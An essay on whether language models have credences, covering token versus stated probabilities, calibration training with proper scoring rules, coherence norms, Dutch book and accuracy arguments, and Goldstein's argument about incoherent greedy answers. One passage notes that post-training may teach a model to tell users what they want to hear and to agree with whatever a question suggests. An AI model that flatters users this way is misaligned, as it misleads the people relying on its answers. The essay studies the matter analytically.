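In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend argue that people who read token probabilities as probabilities of events confuse estimating a distribution with predicting a response. They compare the bare phrase "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to come next. After the bare phrase, an ideal model gives "are" a probability equal to how often it follows that phrase in text. But if "are" is the most frequent next word, it is always the correct answer to the question, so its probability after the question should be close to 1. The two probabilities can therefore differ without any defect in the model.

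Suppose a model has to give an obscure person's date of birth, and its best guess is 22 March 1958. It maximises its accuracy by giving that date with probability 1, even if the date is probably wrong. Researchers usually describe a model as overconfident when the probability of its answer exceeds the probability that the answer is correct. Wagner and Abend call this description a "category error", because the two probabilities were never supposed to match.

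In their framework, what someone says depends on both what they believe and how they turn beliefs into words. Suppose a speaker believes a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Half the time she answers at random, with a 0.7 chance of saying "heads", and half the time she names the likelier side. Overall, she says "heads" with a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. To recover 0.7 from her answers, we would have to know how often she uses each method.

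Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model for the probability itself, which they call second-order prediction. "70%" is then the most accurate answer, so being accurate no longer conflicts with reporting a belief. In the abstract of their position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, they call second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method". They are more cautious in the full text, where they make an exception for a separate probability estimator with its own training.

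They are right that a model can't give its best answer every time and also spread its answers in proportion to its credences. If training has rewarded accuracy, we have no reason to expect the probability of an answer to equal a credence. A model that writes out probabilities avoids this conflict, because it can answer "heads" every time and add "70%".

However, the claim that only written probabilities are sound is too strong. Even in their framework, token probabilities match the probabilities of events if the text comes from people who saw what happened and report it faithfully. They think such text is uncommon, but a quiz book with an answer key seems to be a good example. It gives the correct answer to each question rather than somebody's guess, so a model minimises its log loss by giving each possible answer the probability that it is correct, as far as the model can tell from the question.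 This may be why Nakkiran and colleagues found that pre-trained models were well calibrated, even though the prompts were phrased as questions.

The probabilities a model states in words can also be unreliable. Damani and colleagues took a pre-trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, and rewarded it only for correct answers to questions that draw on several paragraphs of text. They compared the confidence it stated with the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was almost the same, at 0.37 for stated confidence and 0.36 for token probability. But stated confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probability that a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.50 for stated confidence and 0.72 for token probability.

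Damani and colleagues fixed this by adding a Brier score to the reward. If the model gives an answer with a stated confidence of q, and c is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. In the coin example, "heads, 70%" has an expected reward of 0.49 and "tails, 30%" has 0.09, so the model does best by giving the likelier answer with an accurate confidence. Some proper scoring rules don't create this incentive. With log loss in place of the Brier score, an answer that is 60% likely to be correct would have an expected reward of at most 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 would have a reward of 0.

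The new reward reduced the gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. Wagner and Abend accept that current models often write poorly calibrated probabilities, but they attribute this to the models' knowledge and reasoning rather than to the method. The experiment suggests that the reward matters at least as much as knowledge and reasoning, and that training under a proper scoring rule is what makes a probability sound. A developer could also use such a rule on token probabilities, by applying log loss to the token probability of "Yes" on questions with known answers. The best probability for a claim with a 70% chance of being true would again be 0.7.

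### How sharpening turns coherent probabilities into incoherent ones

Training that makes probabilities more extreme can also make them incoherent. The figures below follow from the formulas for temperature and reward, not from an experiment.

A lower temperature had this effect in the example of the film directed by one of three equally likely people. The total probability for the three fell from 1 to 0.6, although the probabilities of each claim and its negation still added up to 1. Reward-based training can have a larger effect. "No" is the correct answer about each person two times out of three, so if β is 0.1, the best probability of "Yes" is only 0.018 for each person and the total is 0.05. These numbers are incoherent only if we read them as credences. They are sensible as a way to answer, because "No" is the likelier answer to each question, even though someone who says "No" to all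 three knows that one of her answers is wrong.

We can't avoid the problem by choosing a gentler form of sharpening. Let g be any rule that replaces each probability with another and keeps a claim and its negation at a total of 1. Suppose that g also preserves the total for three exclusive claims that cover every possibility, with probabilities p, q and 1 − p − q. The negation of the third claim has probability p + q, so

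$$g(p) + g(q) = 1 - g(1-p-q) = g(p+q)$$

The only rule with values between 0 and 1 that satisfies this for every p and q is g(p) = p, which leaves every probability unchanged. Any other such rule makes some coherent set of probabilities incoherent. But if a researcher asks one question with all three names as options, the temperature changes the three probabilities together, so they still add up to 1.

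Sharpening can't produce the answers about the stars by itself, because if the probabilities of "Yes" for a claim and its negation add up to 1, they still do after sharpening. But it can magnify a small tendency to say "Yes". Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.666 when asked whether the number of stars is even and 0.555 when asked whether it is not even. These add up to 1.22. At a temperature of 0.1, they become 0.999 and 0.9, which add up to about 1.9. Two confident answers that contradict each other could therefore come from two hesitant answers with a mild bias toward "Yes". A researcher could check whether training has had this effect on a particular model by comparing its token probabilities before and after post-training.

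### Whether a credence can be 0 or 1

People can have extreme credences without overwhelming evidence, because people can be unreasonable. The objection from extremity assumes that they can't. An extreme credence can also be reasonable. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, describes Lottie, who has one ticket in a fair lottery with 10,000 tickets and a single winner. Her credence that her ticket will lose is 0.9999, and it should be. A credence of 0.999 for the stars would be unreasonable because nothing supports it.

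Credences of exactly 0 and 1 are more controversial. According to a principle called regularity, we should reserve 1 for logical certainties and 0 for contradictions. One reason is that a credence of 1 can never fall under the standard rule for responding to evidence, conditionalisation. When someone learns E, her new credence in A is

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P(A \mid E) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } E)}{P(E)}$$

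If P(A) = 1, then "not A" has probability 0, and so does "not A and E". P(A and E) therefore equals P(E), so the credence in A after learning E is still 1, whatever E is. But if P(A) = 0.999, evidence that is 1,000 times more likely if A is false lowers the odds of A from 999:1 to about even.

Betting provides another reason. Frank Ramsey connected credences with betting behaviour in 1926, and on his approach someone with a credence of 0.999 would risk up to £999 to win £1. If her credence were 1, she would have no objection to a bet in which she wins nothing if she is right and loses everything she owns if she is wrong. Few people would accept such a bet even on Paris being in France. Williamson thinks we should treat the betting definition with some caution, because someone who refuses to gamble on religious grounds still has credences, but he regards bets as a fairly good guide to the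 credences of people who are willing to make them.

He also raises two difficulties for regularity. Conditionalising on E makes the credence in E 1, even if E is only the observation that a coin landed heads. Someone who conditionalises therefore breaks regularity as soon as she learns anything she was not already sure of. Defenders of regularity can adopt another rule, such as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's, which allows an observation to raise a credence to 0.99, say, rather than 1.

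The other difficulty concerns infinitely many tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at least one tail is 0.999 for ten tosses and rises towards 1 as the number of tosses grows. For an infinite sequence it is exactly 1, but heads every time is still as possible as any other particular sequence. Williamson concludes that probability 1 is not the same as certainty, and that someone could have a credence of 1 that there will be at least one tail without believing it outright.

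Some philosophers go further and allow probability 1 for ordinary knowledge. Williamson argues that a person's evidence consists of what she knows. If so, everything she knows has probability 1 on her evidence, including the fact that Paris is in France. This probability measures how strongly her evidence supports a proposition, and her actual credence may be lower. A probability of 1 does not have to be dogmatic on this view, because it can fall if she later loses the knowledge, for example by coming across misleading evidence.

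Most of this dispute doesn't apply to language models, because softmax never produces exactly 0 or 1 from finite logits. Exact 0s and 1s come from rounding or from software that removes or forces tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, a gap of 17 between two logits is enough for the larger probability to round to 1, while the smaller is still stored as about 0.00000004. Keeling and Street note that very small probabilities can likewise round to 0, which is one reason software works with their logarithms. Exact values also occur in published data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an analysis that left out control tokens, which mark things such as the end of a message, when their reported probability was exactly 1 (a log-probability of zero).

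Softmax probabilities are, if anything, not extreme enough for the probability axioms, which require a credence of exactly 1 in a logical truth. A model can't give "Yes" a probability of exactly 1, even when asked whether every bachelor is a bachelor. But it can get arbitrarily close, so this is a poor reason to deny that models have credences.

### Overconfidence and settled choices of answer

When a token probability is extreme and the evidence is weak, the model may have an overconfident credence, or the number may reflect a settled choice of answer. People often make such choices. Williamson discusses an observation by the philosophers Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre about the question "Which team do you believe will win the league?" A fan may name the likeliest winner even if she thinks that team probably won't win. If we asked her a hundred times, she might name the same team every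 time. Treating the frequency of her answers as her credence would then give a credence of 1, when her actual credence was perhaps 0.3.

Damani and colleagues suggest that token probabilities in their experiment were too high because the model typically commits to an answer while reasoning, before it starts writing the final answer. Suppose that the model's reasoning reaches Fincher in 70 of 100 runs and somebody else in the other 30, and that the final name has a probability of 0.999 in every run. The 0.999 shows only that the model repeats the conclusion it has just written. The split between runs is a better sign of how unsure the model was, although it too could differ from the model's credence.

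Suppose now that a model answers "heads" with a probability of 0.992 for a single hidden toss. An overconfident credence of 0.992 and a credence of 0.7 with a settled choice predict the same answer, but they differ elsewhere if the model acts on its credence:

| Test | Credence of 0.992 | Credence of 0.7 and a settled choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the probability of heads | About 99% | About 70% |
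| Offer a bet that wins £1 on heads and loses £10 on tails | Accepts | Declines |
| Score 1 for a right answer, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer | Answers | Gives no answer |
| Add evidence ten times likelier if the coin landed tails | Credence in heads falls to 0.93 | Credence in heads falls to 0.19 |

The size of the change in token probability is also informative. If a credence of 0.7 in "heads" falls to 0.19, "tails" becomes the better answer. Under a reward for correct answers with β = 0.1, and a reference model that tracks the credence, the best probability of "heads" would then drop from 0.992 to about 0.0005. The odds would change by a factor of more than 270,000, though the evidence justifies only a factor of ten. Such a sudden switch, at the point where the evidence becomes evenly balanced, would suggest a settled choice. If the model instead had an overconfident credence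 that followed the rules of probability, its odds would change only by a factor of ten, and it would still answer "heads".

Written probabilities are weaker evidence than the other tests. A model might write "70%" because the prompt states the coin's bias, or because people often write such figures in similar contexts. Williamson connects outright belief with a willingness to rely on a claim as a premise when deciding what to do. A model's decisions are harder to explain as repetition of a number, especially if the stakes vary and the prompt contains no probabilities. If the model accepts the risky bet, answers despite the heavy penalty and keeps its answer when given moderate contrary evidence, an overconfident credence is the better explanation. Explaining an extreme probability as a settled choice is justified only if the model's behaviour shows a lower degree of confidence somewhere,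 because otherwise the same explanation could excuse any extreme number.

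## How much coherence a system needs to have credences

Suppose that a model's token probabilities for a claim p and its negation add up to 1.2, and that neither the bridge principle nor the sampling settings explain the excess. A critic who concludes from this that the model has no credences assumes that credences have to be coherent. Philosophers disagree about whether they do because they disagree about what credences are.

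### Three accounts of credence

The strictest account comes from decision theory. Frank Ramsey and, later, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive an agent's credences from her preferences. Savage considered acts, such as taking an umbrella, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world. If an agent's preferences between acts satisfy certain axioms, there is a probability function P and a utility function u (a measure of how much she values each outcome) such that she likes act f at least as much as act g exactly when

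$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \ge \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

where s ranges over the possible states. One of the axioms is that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. In a blog post on whether language models have beliefs, Wilder explains that we can call P the agent's belief, because she acts as if she were maximising expected utility with those probabilities.

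On a strict reading, an agent has credences only if her preferences satisfy the axioms, so credences are coherent by definition. On this reading, but not on the other accounts, Goldstein's argument that language models can never be ideally rational would seriously threaten the claim that they have credences.

The theorem doesn't justify the strict reading. It shows that satisfying the axioms is enough for an agent to have a representation of this kind, but leaves open whether agents who violate them, including most people, have credences. The probabilities can also depend on an assumption about utility. If someone is indifferent between receiving £100 if p is true and receiving £100 if p is false, her credence in p could be 0.5, but it could also be 0.8 if money would be worth four times as much to her when p is false.

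The theorem is also hard to apply to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we can offer a model a bet, or promise to pay it according to its Brier score, but it can't receive the money and might not care about it. One alternative is to start from comparative beliefs, such as the belief that rain is at least as likely as snow. Konek examines three ways of explaining credence with comparative beliefs and representation theorems. Starting from comparisons avoids the problem of payment, because a model can compare two claims even if it has nothing to gain, but the comparisons must still follow their own rules.

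Interpretationists require only approximate coherence. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett all defended versions of this view. Davidson thought that we can understand a speaker only if we assume that most of her beliefs are true and that they largely fit together. Lewis was more forgiving, since he thought we should also attribute to her the mistakes we would have made with her evidence and training.

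Wilder describes a scale. At one end is an agent whose response in one situation doesn't help us predict its responses in others, and who can't really be said to have beliefs. At the other end is a perfect Bayesian, whose behaviour we could predict entirely from her prior probabilities and utilities. He argues that we need some standard of rationality to interpret anything in between, because we can explain any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and desires. In the Milky Way example, we could explain the model's two "Yes" answers by attributing to it a credence of 0.5 and a strong desire to agree. That explanation is useful only if it also helps us predict what the model does elsewhere.

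Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, because small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The other is that the model gives different answers because it has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and those answers need not match its beliefs.

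Treating each conversation as a separate agent doesn't seem enough to dismiss the incoherence between the two answers about the stars. We asked the questions in different conversations, so no single agent would have given both answers. But every new conversation starts with the model in the same state, and neither question contains any evidence about the number of stars, so if the two agents have credences about the stars, they should have the same ones. The separate-agent reply is more convincing for long conversations, where a model has taken on a character or received information that another conversation lacks.

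Mentalists hold that a credence is an inner state, and that choices and answers are only evidence of it. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a version defended by Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, on which a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right causal role. Such states can be incoherent, since one could represent p with a strength of 0.8 while another represents not-p with a strength of 0.4. In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) also take credences to be states of mind, but they think a credence of 0.8 in rain is a belief that rain is 80% likely given the evidence. Credences can be incoherent on this view too, because someone could believe both that p is 80% likely and that not-p is 40% likely, just as she could hold other beliefs that can't both be true.

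Some evidence suggests that networks can have inner states of roughly this kind. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode the probability of each hidden state given the sequence so far. Encoding these probabilities is very different from having a credence about the stars, as a chatbot might, but the experiment shows that training a network to predict the next token can produce something like a credence about the process that generates the tokens.

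Even mentalists can't allow unlimited incoherence. An inner state is a credence in p partly because of what strengthens it and what it causes. If evidence for p and evidence against p both strengthened the state, it would be more natural to say that it represents how much the model has read about the subject.

### Four criteria for belief-like representations

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on both traditions to propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They apply these criteria to a model's activations, which researchers often read with a probe, a separate model that predicts from them whether the language model treats a sentence as true.

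Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions we expect the model to be able to answer. If they are credences, they should do well under a proper scoring rule. High accuracy is not enough to show that they are credences, because many other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth on settled questions. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts, but when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

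Coherence requires the readings to come close to obeying the probability axioms and to stay the same when a sentence is rephrased. The method that produces them must also work for combinations of sentences, so if it works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author", it must work when "and" joins them. Coherence is not enough to show that the readings are credences, because what most Westerners believe might be nearly as coherent as what is true, and a coherent reading could track either.

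Uniformity requires the same method of reading a model's credences to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Somewhat discouraging evidence comes from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false statements about cities can differ between affirmative and negative sentences.

The criterion of use requires the model to tend to rely on the representation to produce its output, as an agent relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers changed the activations that represent "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model represented this claim as false, and the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that it had been using the representation.

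A representation can meet each of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria for belief to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it does on them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. This seems right for systems we understand so poorly, but Herrmann and Levinstein do not say how much coherence is enough. We therefore can't use their criteria to show that a model whose probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1.2 has no credences.

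Token probabilities are also outputs rather than internal representations, and they could be incoherent even if a representation inside the same model is coherent.

### What the Dutch book and accuracy arguments establish

Someone with a credence of 0.8 in p and 0.4 in not-p, betting at prices that match her credences, would pay £80 for a bet that returns £100 if p is true and £40 for a bet that returns £100 if p is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so she spends £120 and gets back £100. A set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example with a much smaller incoherence, in which someone has credences of 0.51 in a claim and in its negation, and pays $1.02 for a certain $1. If her credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker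 could guarantee her a loss by buying the bets from her instead.

Critics of the Dutch book argument point out that people can refuse to bet, and that bookmakers don't know people's credences. Defenders reply that the loss only reveals an inconsistency, such as valuing two bets at £120 in total when together they are certain to return £100. Only the defenders' version of the argument has much relevance to a language model, which has no money to lose.

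The accuracy argument does not involve betting. It penalises each credence with the Brier score and adds up the penalties.

| Credence in p and in not-p | Penalty if p is true | Penalty if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.00 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98 |

Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 have a lower penalty in both cases, so she can know that they are more accurate without knowing whether p is true. The same goes for any coherent pair with a credence in p between about 0.684 and 0.707. Hofweber and colleagues cite a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. According to the theorem, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is more accurate however the world turns out. Under the Brier score, no coherent set of credences has an alternative that is more accurate in every case.

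Coherent credences can still be less accurate than incoherent ones. If p is true, someone who is certain that it is false has a penalty of 2, ten times that of the person with credences of 0.8 in p and 0.4 in its negation. The argument shows only that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate whether p is true or false.

Both arguments start from the premise that the person has credences of 0.8 and 0.4, and conclude that something is wrong with them. If she had no credences, there would be no prices to exploit and no numbers to score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the Dutch book argument as concluding that people ought to satisfy the axioms. Bruno de Finetti, who identified degrees of belief with betting prices, used the word "incoherent" for degrees of belief that allow a Dutch book, so he clearly thought that people could have incoherent degrees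 of belief. A critic who wants to infer that a model has no credences needs an account of what credences are, such as the strict reading of Savage. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* similarly notes that trying to justify the axioms leads back to the question of what it means to have a credence.

### Whether coherence is a norm for language models

Hofweber and colleagues keep the same separation in the Minimal Assent Connection, their definition of a model's credence. They think that a rational model's total probability of assenting to not-p should equal its total probability of dissenting from p:

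$$as(\neg p) = ds(p)$$

If ds(p) = as(¬p) and as(p) = ds(¬p), the credences in p and not-p add up to 1. But Hofweber and colleagues regard these equations as at best norms of rationality, so a model that violates them still has credences but is less rational.

They think this norm applies only to some models, because the standard of correctness for beliefs is truth. Someone who falsely believes that she is the head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, but nothing would be wrong with her merely imagining it. They argue that the internal states of a purely pre-trained model are correct if they help to predict text. A false but simple picture of the world would fully meet that standard if it predicted the text best.

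Developers could make truth the standard for a model's states by fine-tuning the model with human ratings that reward truthfulness, connecting it to the world through a camera, or training it on text that they selected *because* it was true. Training it on text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. Once truth is the standard for a model's states, the accuracy argument applies to the model as it does to us.

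The formula that defines credence gives a number for every language model, but Hofweber and colleagues also think that purely pre-trained models generally have no beliefs. For those models, the number would be the strength of a belief that does not exist. They allow for this by saying that the formula measures strength of belief if we can talk about belief in the model at all. But then a purely pre-trained model lacks credences because of what its training was for, and making its answers perfectly coherent would not give it any.

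Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't infer how a system succeeds from what its training optimises, which is a serious objection to the argument from the aim of training. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet we track the truth in some areas because doing so helps us reproduce. Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that training a model to predict a physics textbook could select for internal states that track physics.

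Hofweber and colleagues could answer that a state can track the truth without having truth as its standard of correctness, since a false state that predicts text well is still successful. But a false belief that helps someone have more children is successful in the same sense, and we still call it defective as a belief. If human beliefs can have truth as their standard even though evolution selects for reproduction, Hofweber and colleagues need to explain why a pre-trained model's states can't.

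The usual post-training also may not aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can reward only what they think is true, and Herrmann and Levinstein describe this training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. If a model learns to agree with whatever a question suggests because raters like agreement, post-training could make its answers *less* coherent.

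Hofweber and colleagues also argue that we can't require coherence from a model that has to learn incoherent text. But disagreement between writers doesn't by itself make a good model of their text incoherent. Suppose 60% of writers would answer "yes" to p and "no" to not-p, and the other 40% would do the opposite. A model that matched these frequencies would give "yes" a probability of 0.6 after p and 0.4 after not-p, which sum to 1. Incoherence can arise if different people write about the two questions. If enthusiasts mostly discuss whether a treatment works, and sceptics mostly discuss whether it is useless, "yes" could have a probability of 0.9 after both questions.

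Incoherence after post-training is hard to interpret. Contradictory answers might be a failure of rationality, or they might reflect what the model correctly learned about its training text. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these explanations by training models on text whose coherence the researchers control.

### Whether human incoherence is a fair comparison

People break the probability axioms too, and we don't usually conclude that they have no degrees of confidence. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is called the conjunction fallacy, and it is an error because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so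 the first claim can't be more probable than the second.

Some psychologists explain such errors as noise in a process that would otherwise follow the rules of probability. In a model by Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, a person estimates the probability of an event by recalling a sample of cases and counting those in which it happened. For each case, there is a chance d that she misreads whether it happened. If the true proportion is P(A), her average estimate is

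$$(1-d)\,P(A) + d\,(1-P(A)) = (1-2d)\,P(A) + d$$

With d = 0.1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 on average and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.18. These still add up to 1, so she obeys the negation rule on average, even though individual estimates vary. But if three exclusive possibilities each have a probability of 1/3, her average estimates add up to 1.1 instead of 1. Random misreading can therefore cause systematic violations of some probability rules but not others.

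It can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose Linda has a 0.05 chance of being a bank teller and a 0.04 chance of being a feminist bank teller. The average estimates are 0.14 and 0.132, which are in the right order. But if each estimate comes from a separate sample of ten cases, the estimate for feminist bank teller is higher about 35% of the time. To explain why most people make the mistake, we need a further assumption, such as a higher rate of misreading for combined events. With d = 0.15 for the conjunction, its average estimate rises to 0.178, above the 0.14 for bank teller.

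The comparison carries over to language models in that incoherent answers don't rule out having credences. A critic's standard is too strict if it implies that Tversky and Kahneman's participants had no credences.

The noise explanation applies less well to language models than to people. A person who estimates the same probability twice may draw different samples, but a model that reads the same prompt twice gives essentially the same token probabilities. Any noise in those probabilities has to come from differences between prompts, such as wording or the order of options. A model may also repeat the conjunction fallacy simply because it has learned how people write. It would then not need anything like the process that causes the error in people.

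We also have other reasons to think that people have credences. People act on their credences for years, in largely unrelated situations, and we know from our own case what being unsure is like. Herrmann and Levinstein note that language models share neither our kind of brain nor our evolutionary and cultural history. We tolerate incoherence in people partly because of this background, so we need evidence from a model's behaviour or internal states before we tolerate the same incoherence in the model.

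### Degrees of incoherence

We can measure how incoherent a set of credences is. One measure is the guaranteed loss from a Dutch book, adjusted for the size of the bets, since doubling the stakes would double the loss. Another is the distance to the nearest coherent set of credences. A third is how much accuracy the agent is certain to miss out on.

For a claim and its negation, all three measures depend on e, the gap between the sum of the credences and 1. The loss on £100 bets is £100 × |e|, the straight-line distance to the nearest coherent pair is |e|/√2, and the avoidable Brier penalty is e²/2. The table applies these formulas to the pair 0.8 and 0.4, to a pair with the average gap that Li and colleagues measured in Qwen3.8-27B, and to the Milky Way example.

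| Pair | Gap | Sure loss on £100 bets | Distance to nearest coherent pair | Avoidable Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.200 | £20.00 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Average gap in Qwen3.8-27B | 0.293 | £29.30 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 and 0.9 | 0.899 | £89.90 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

By the first two measures, the answers about the stars are about 4.5 times as incoherent as probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. By the third, they are about 20 times as incoherent, because the Brier score squares the errors. So saying that one model is "twice as incoherent" as another means little without specifying the measure.

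Philosophers disagree about which measure of incoherence matters. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, argues that the size of a possible Dutch book is a poor measure of how well someone's credences guide their actions, and prefers proper scoring rules. He also argues that if the rules for accuracy and practical value are similar enough, there is always some way of moving incoherent credences towards coherence that is guaranteed to improve both.

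Conditionalisation, the usual rule for learning from evidence, isn't defined for an agent whose credences are incoherent to begin with. *Updating incoherent credences* (De Bona and Staffel 2021) proposes that such an agent should avoid plans for responding to evidence that would make her vulnerable to a larger sure loss. This advice only makes sense if incoherent agents have credences.

The size of the gap doesn't tell us whether the incoherence is random or systematic. Suppose that a model has a credence of c in p, and that its token probabilities are c plus an error for p and 1 − c plus an error for not-p. Each error has a fixed part b, such as a tendency to say "Yes", and a random part that depends on the wording. The gap is then

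$$e = 2b + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

where the two ε terms are the random parts. If we average the gap over many claims and wordings, keeping its sign, the random parts tend to cancel and we are left with 2b. Averaging the absolute size of the gap hides the difference. A model whose gaps are always +0.2 gets the same result as one whose gaps are +0.2 half of the time and −0.2 the other half.

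Random error is easier to reconcile with stable credences than systematic error is, because averaging over wordings reduces it. A fixed tendency to say "Yes" is also fairly harmless if we know about it, because we can subtract it. If a model gives 0.8 to p and 0.4 to not-p, and the tendency adds the same amount to both, then that amount is 0.1 and the credence in p is 0.7, which is also the nearest coherent value. But this calculation assumes that there is a credence to recover. If the errors depended on the subject in a way that no simple rule captured, we could still calculate a number for each claim, but we would have little reason to call it a credence.

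A small gap isn't evidence of credences either. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5 after every question. It satisfies the negation rule but doesn't distinguish between any two claims. Now suppose another model gives 0.9 and 0.3 for one claim and its negation, 0.6 and 0.6 for a second, and 0.3 and 0.9 for a third. It breaks the rule by 0.2 every time, but whenever its probability for a claim is lower, its probability for the negation is higher by the same amount. This model is a much better candidate for having credences, so researchers should report how the two probabilities vary together across claims as well as the average gap.

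## The argument that coherent token probabilities still produce incoherent answers

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that a model with perfectly coherent token probabilities could still give answers that contradict one another. He thinks this flaw affects any system that works by predicting the next word. His argument is about what a model writes, including the probabilities it states and the bets it accepts. This leaves open whether the argument also applies when researchers read token probabilities directly.

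### Semantic coherence

Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model would have semantically coherent token probabilities. The probability of each answer would depend on how likely the model takes the corresponding proposition to be, so its answers to related questions would fit together. The model would have to give consistent answers about a claim and its negation. It would also have to avoid the conjunction fallacy, so it couldn't give "yes" a probability of 0.8 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for "A and B". Goldstein ignores evasive replies, citing Hofweber and colleagues' ratio as a way to remove them. Herrmann and Levinstein use "semantic coherence" similarly, to mean consistency between rephrased or closely related sentences.

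His reason for the assumption, which comes from Jerry Fodor, is that reasoning with sentences reliably leads from truths to truths only if it respects what the sentences mean. He also mentions the "reversal curse", a failure that Berglund and colleagues discovered. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not answer the question "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" GPT-4 made such mistakes much less often than GPT-3, which suggests that better models come closer to semantic coherence.

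Semantically coherent token probabilities are not necessarily credences. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a token probability of 0.7 is an estimate of how often a token occurs, and that a model can predict tokens perfectly while giving a high probability to a false statement. A model can be semantically coherent just by reproducing how opinion is divided among consistent writers.

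*Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) argues that language models are open to Dutch books because they give different probabilities to sentences that mean the same thing. Better training might fix that problem, but Goldstein's argument would still apply because it assumes that the token probabilities are coherent.

### Three hypotheses and a sure loss

Suppose that A and B can't both be true, and that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 for each. Semantic coherence then requires a probability of 0.8 for "A or B". If the model uses greedy selection, which always outputs the most probable token, it will answer "no" to A, "no" to B and "yes" to "A or B". These answers are inconsistent. But philosophers such as Mandelkern and Dorst think that people may properly answer questions with their best guess, so Goldstein doesn't rely on this example and turns to probabilities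 and bets instead.

In his main example, the model divides its probability between three hypotheses about how likely A and B are. Each hypothesis is coherent.

| Hypothesis | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| P2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| P3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

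When we ask how likely A is, the token "30%" has a probability of 0.4, while "10%" and "20%" have 0.3 each, so the model answers "30%". It likewise answers "40%" for B. But P2 and P3 both assign 30% to "A or B", which gives the token "30%" a total probability of 0.6, so the model answers "30%". To be consistent with its other two answers, it should have answered "70%".

Goldstein then imagines a prompt that puts the model in a casino with $1,000. For each proposition, the model must name the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true. If its token probabilities follow the same pattern, it will buy the bet on A for $30, buy the bet on B for $40 and sell the bet on "A or B" for $30. It will have spent $40 more than it received.

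| Outcome | Net cost of the bets | Bet on A | Bet on B | Bet on "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −$40 | +$100 | $0 | −$100 | −$40 |
| B is true | −$40 | $0 | +$100 | −$100 | −$40 |
| Neither is true | −$40 | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$40 |

Greedy selection picks the most probable answer to each question separately. It picks P1's answers for A and for B because the other hypotheses split their probability among different answers. It rejects P1's answer for "A or B" because the other hypotheses give the same answer, and their combined probability is higher. The selected answers are therefore incoherent as a set, even though each hypothesis is coherent.

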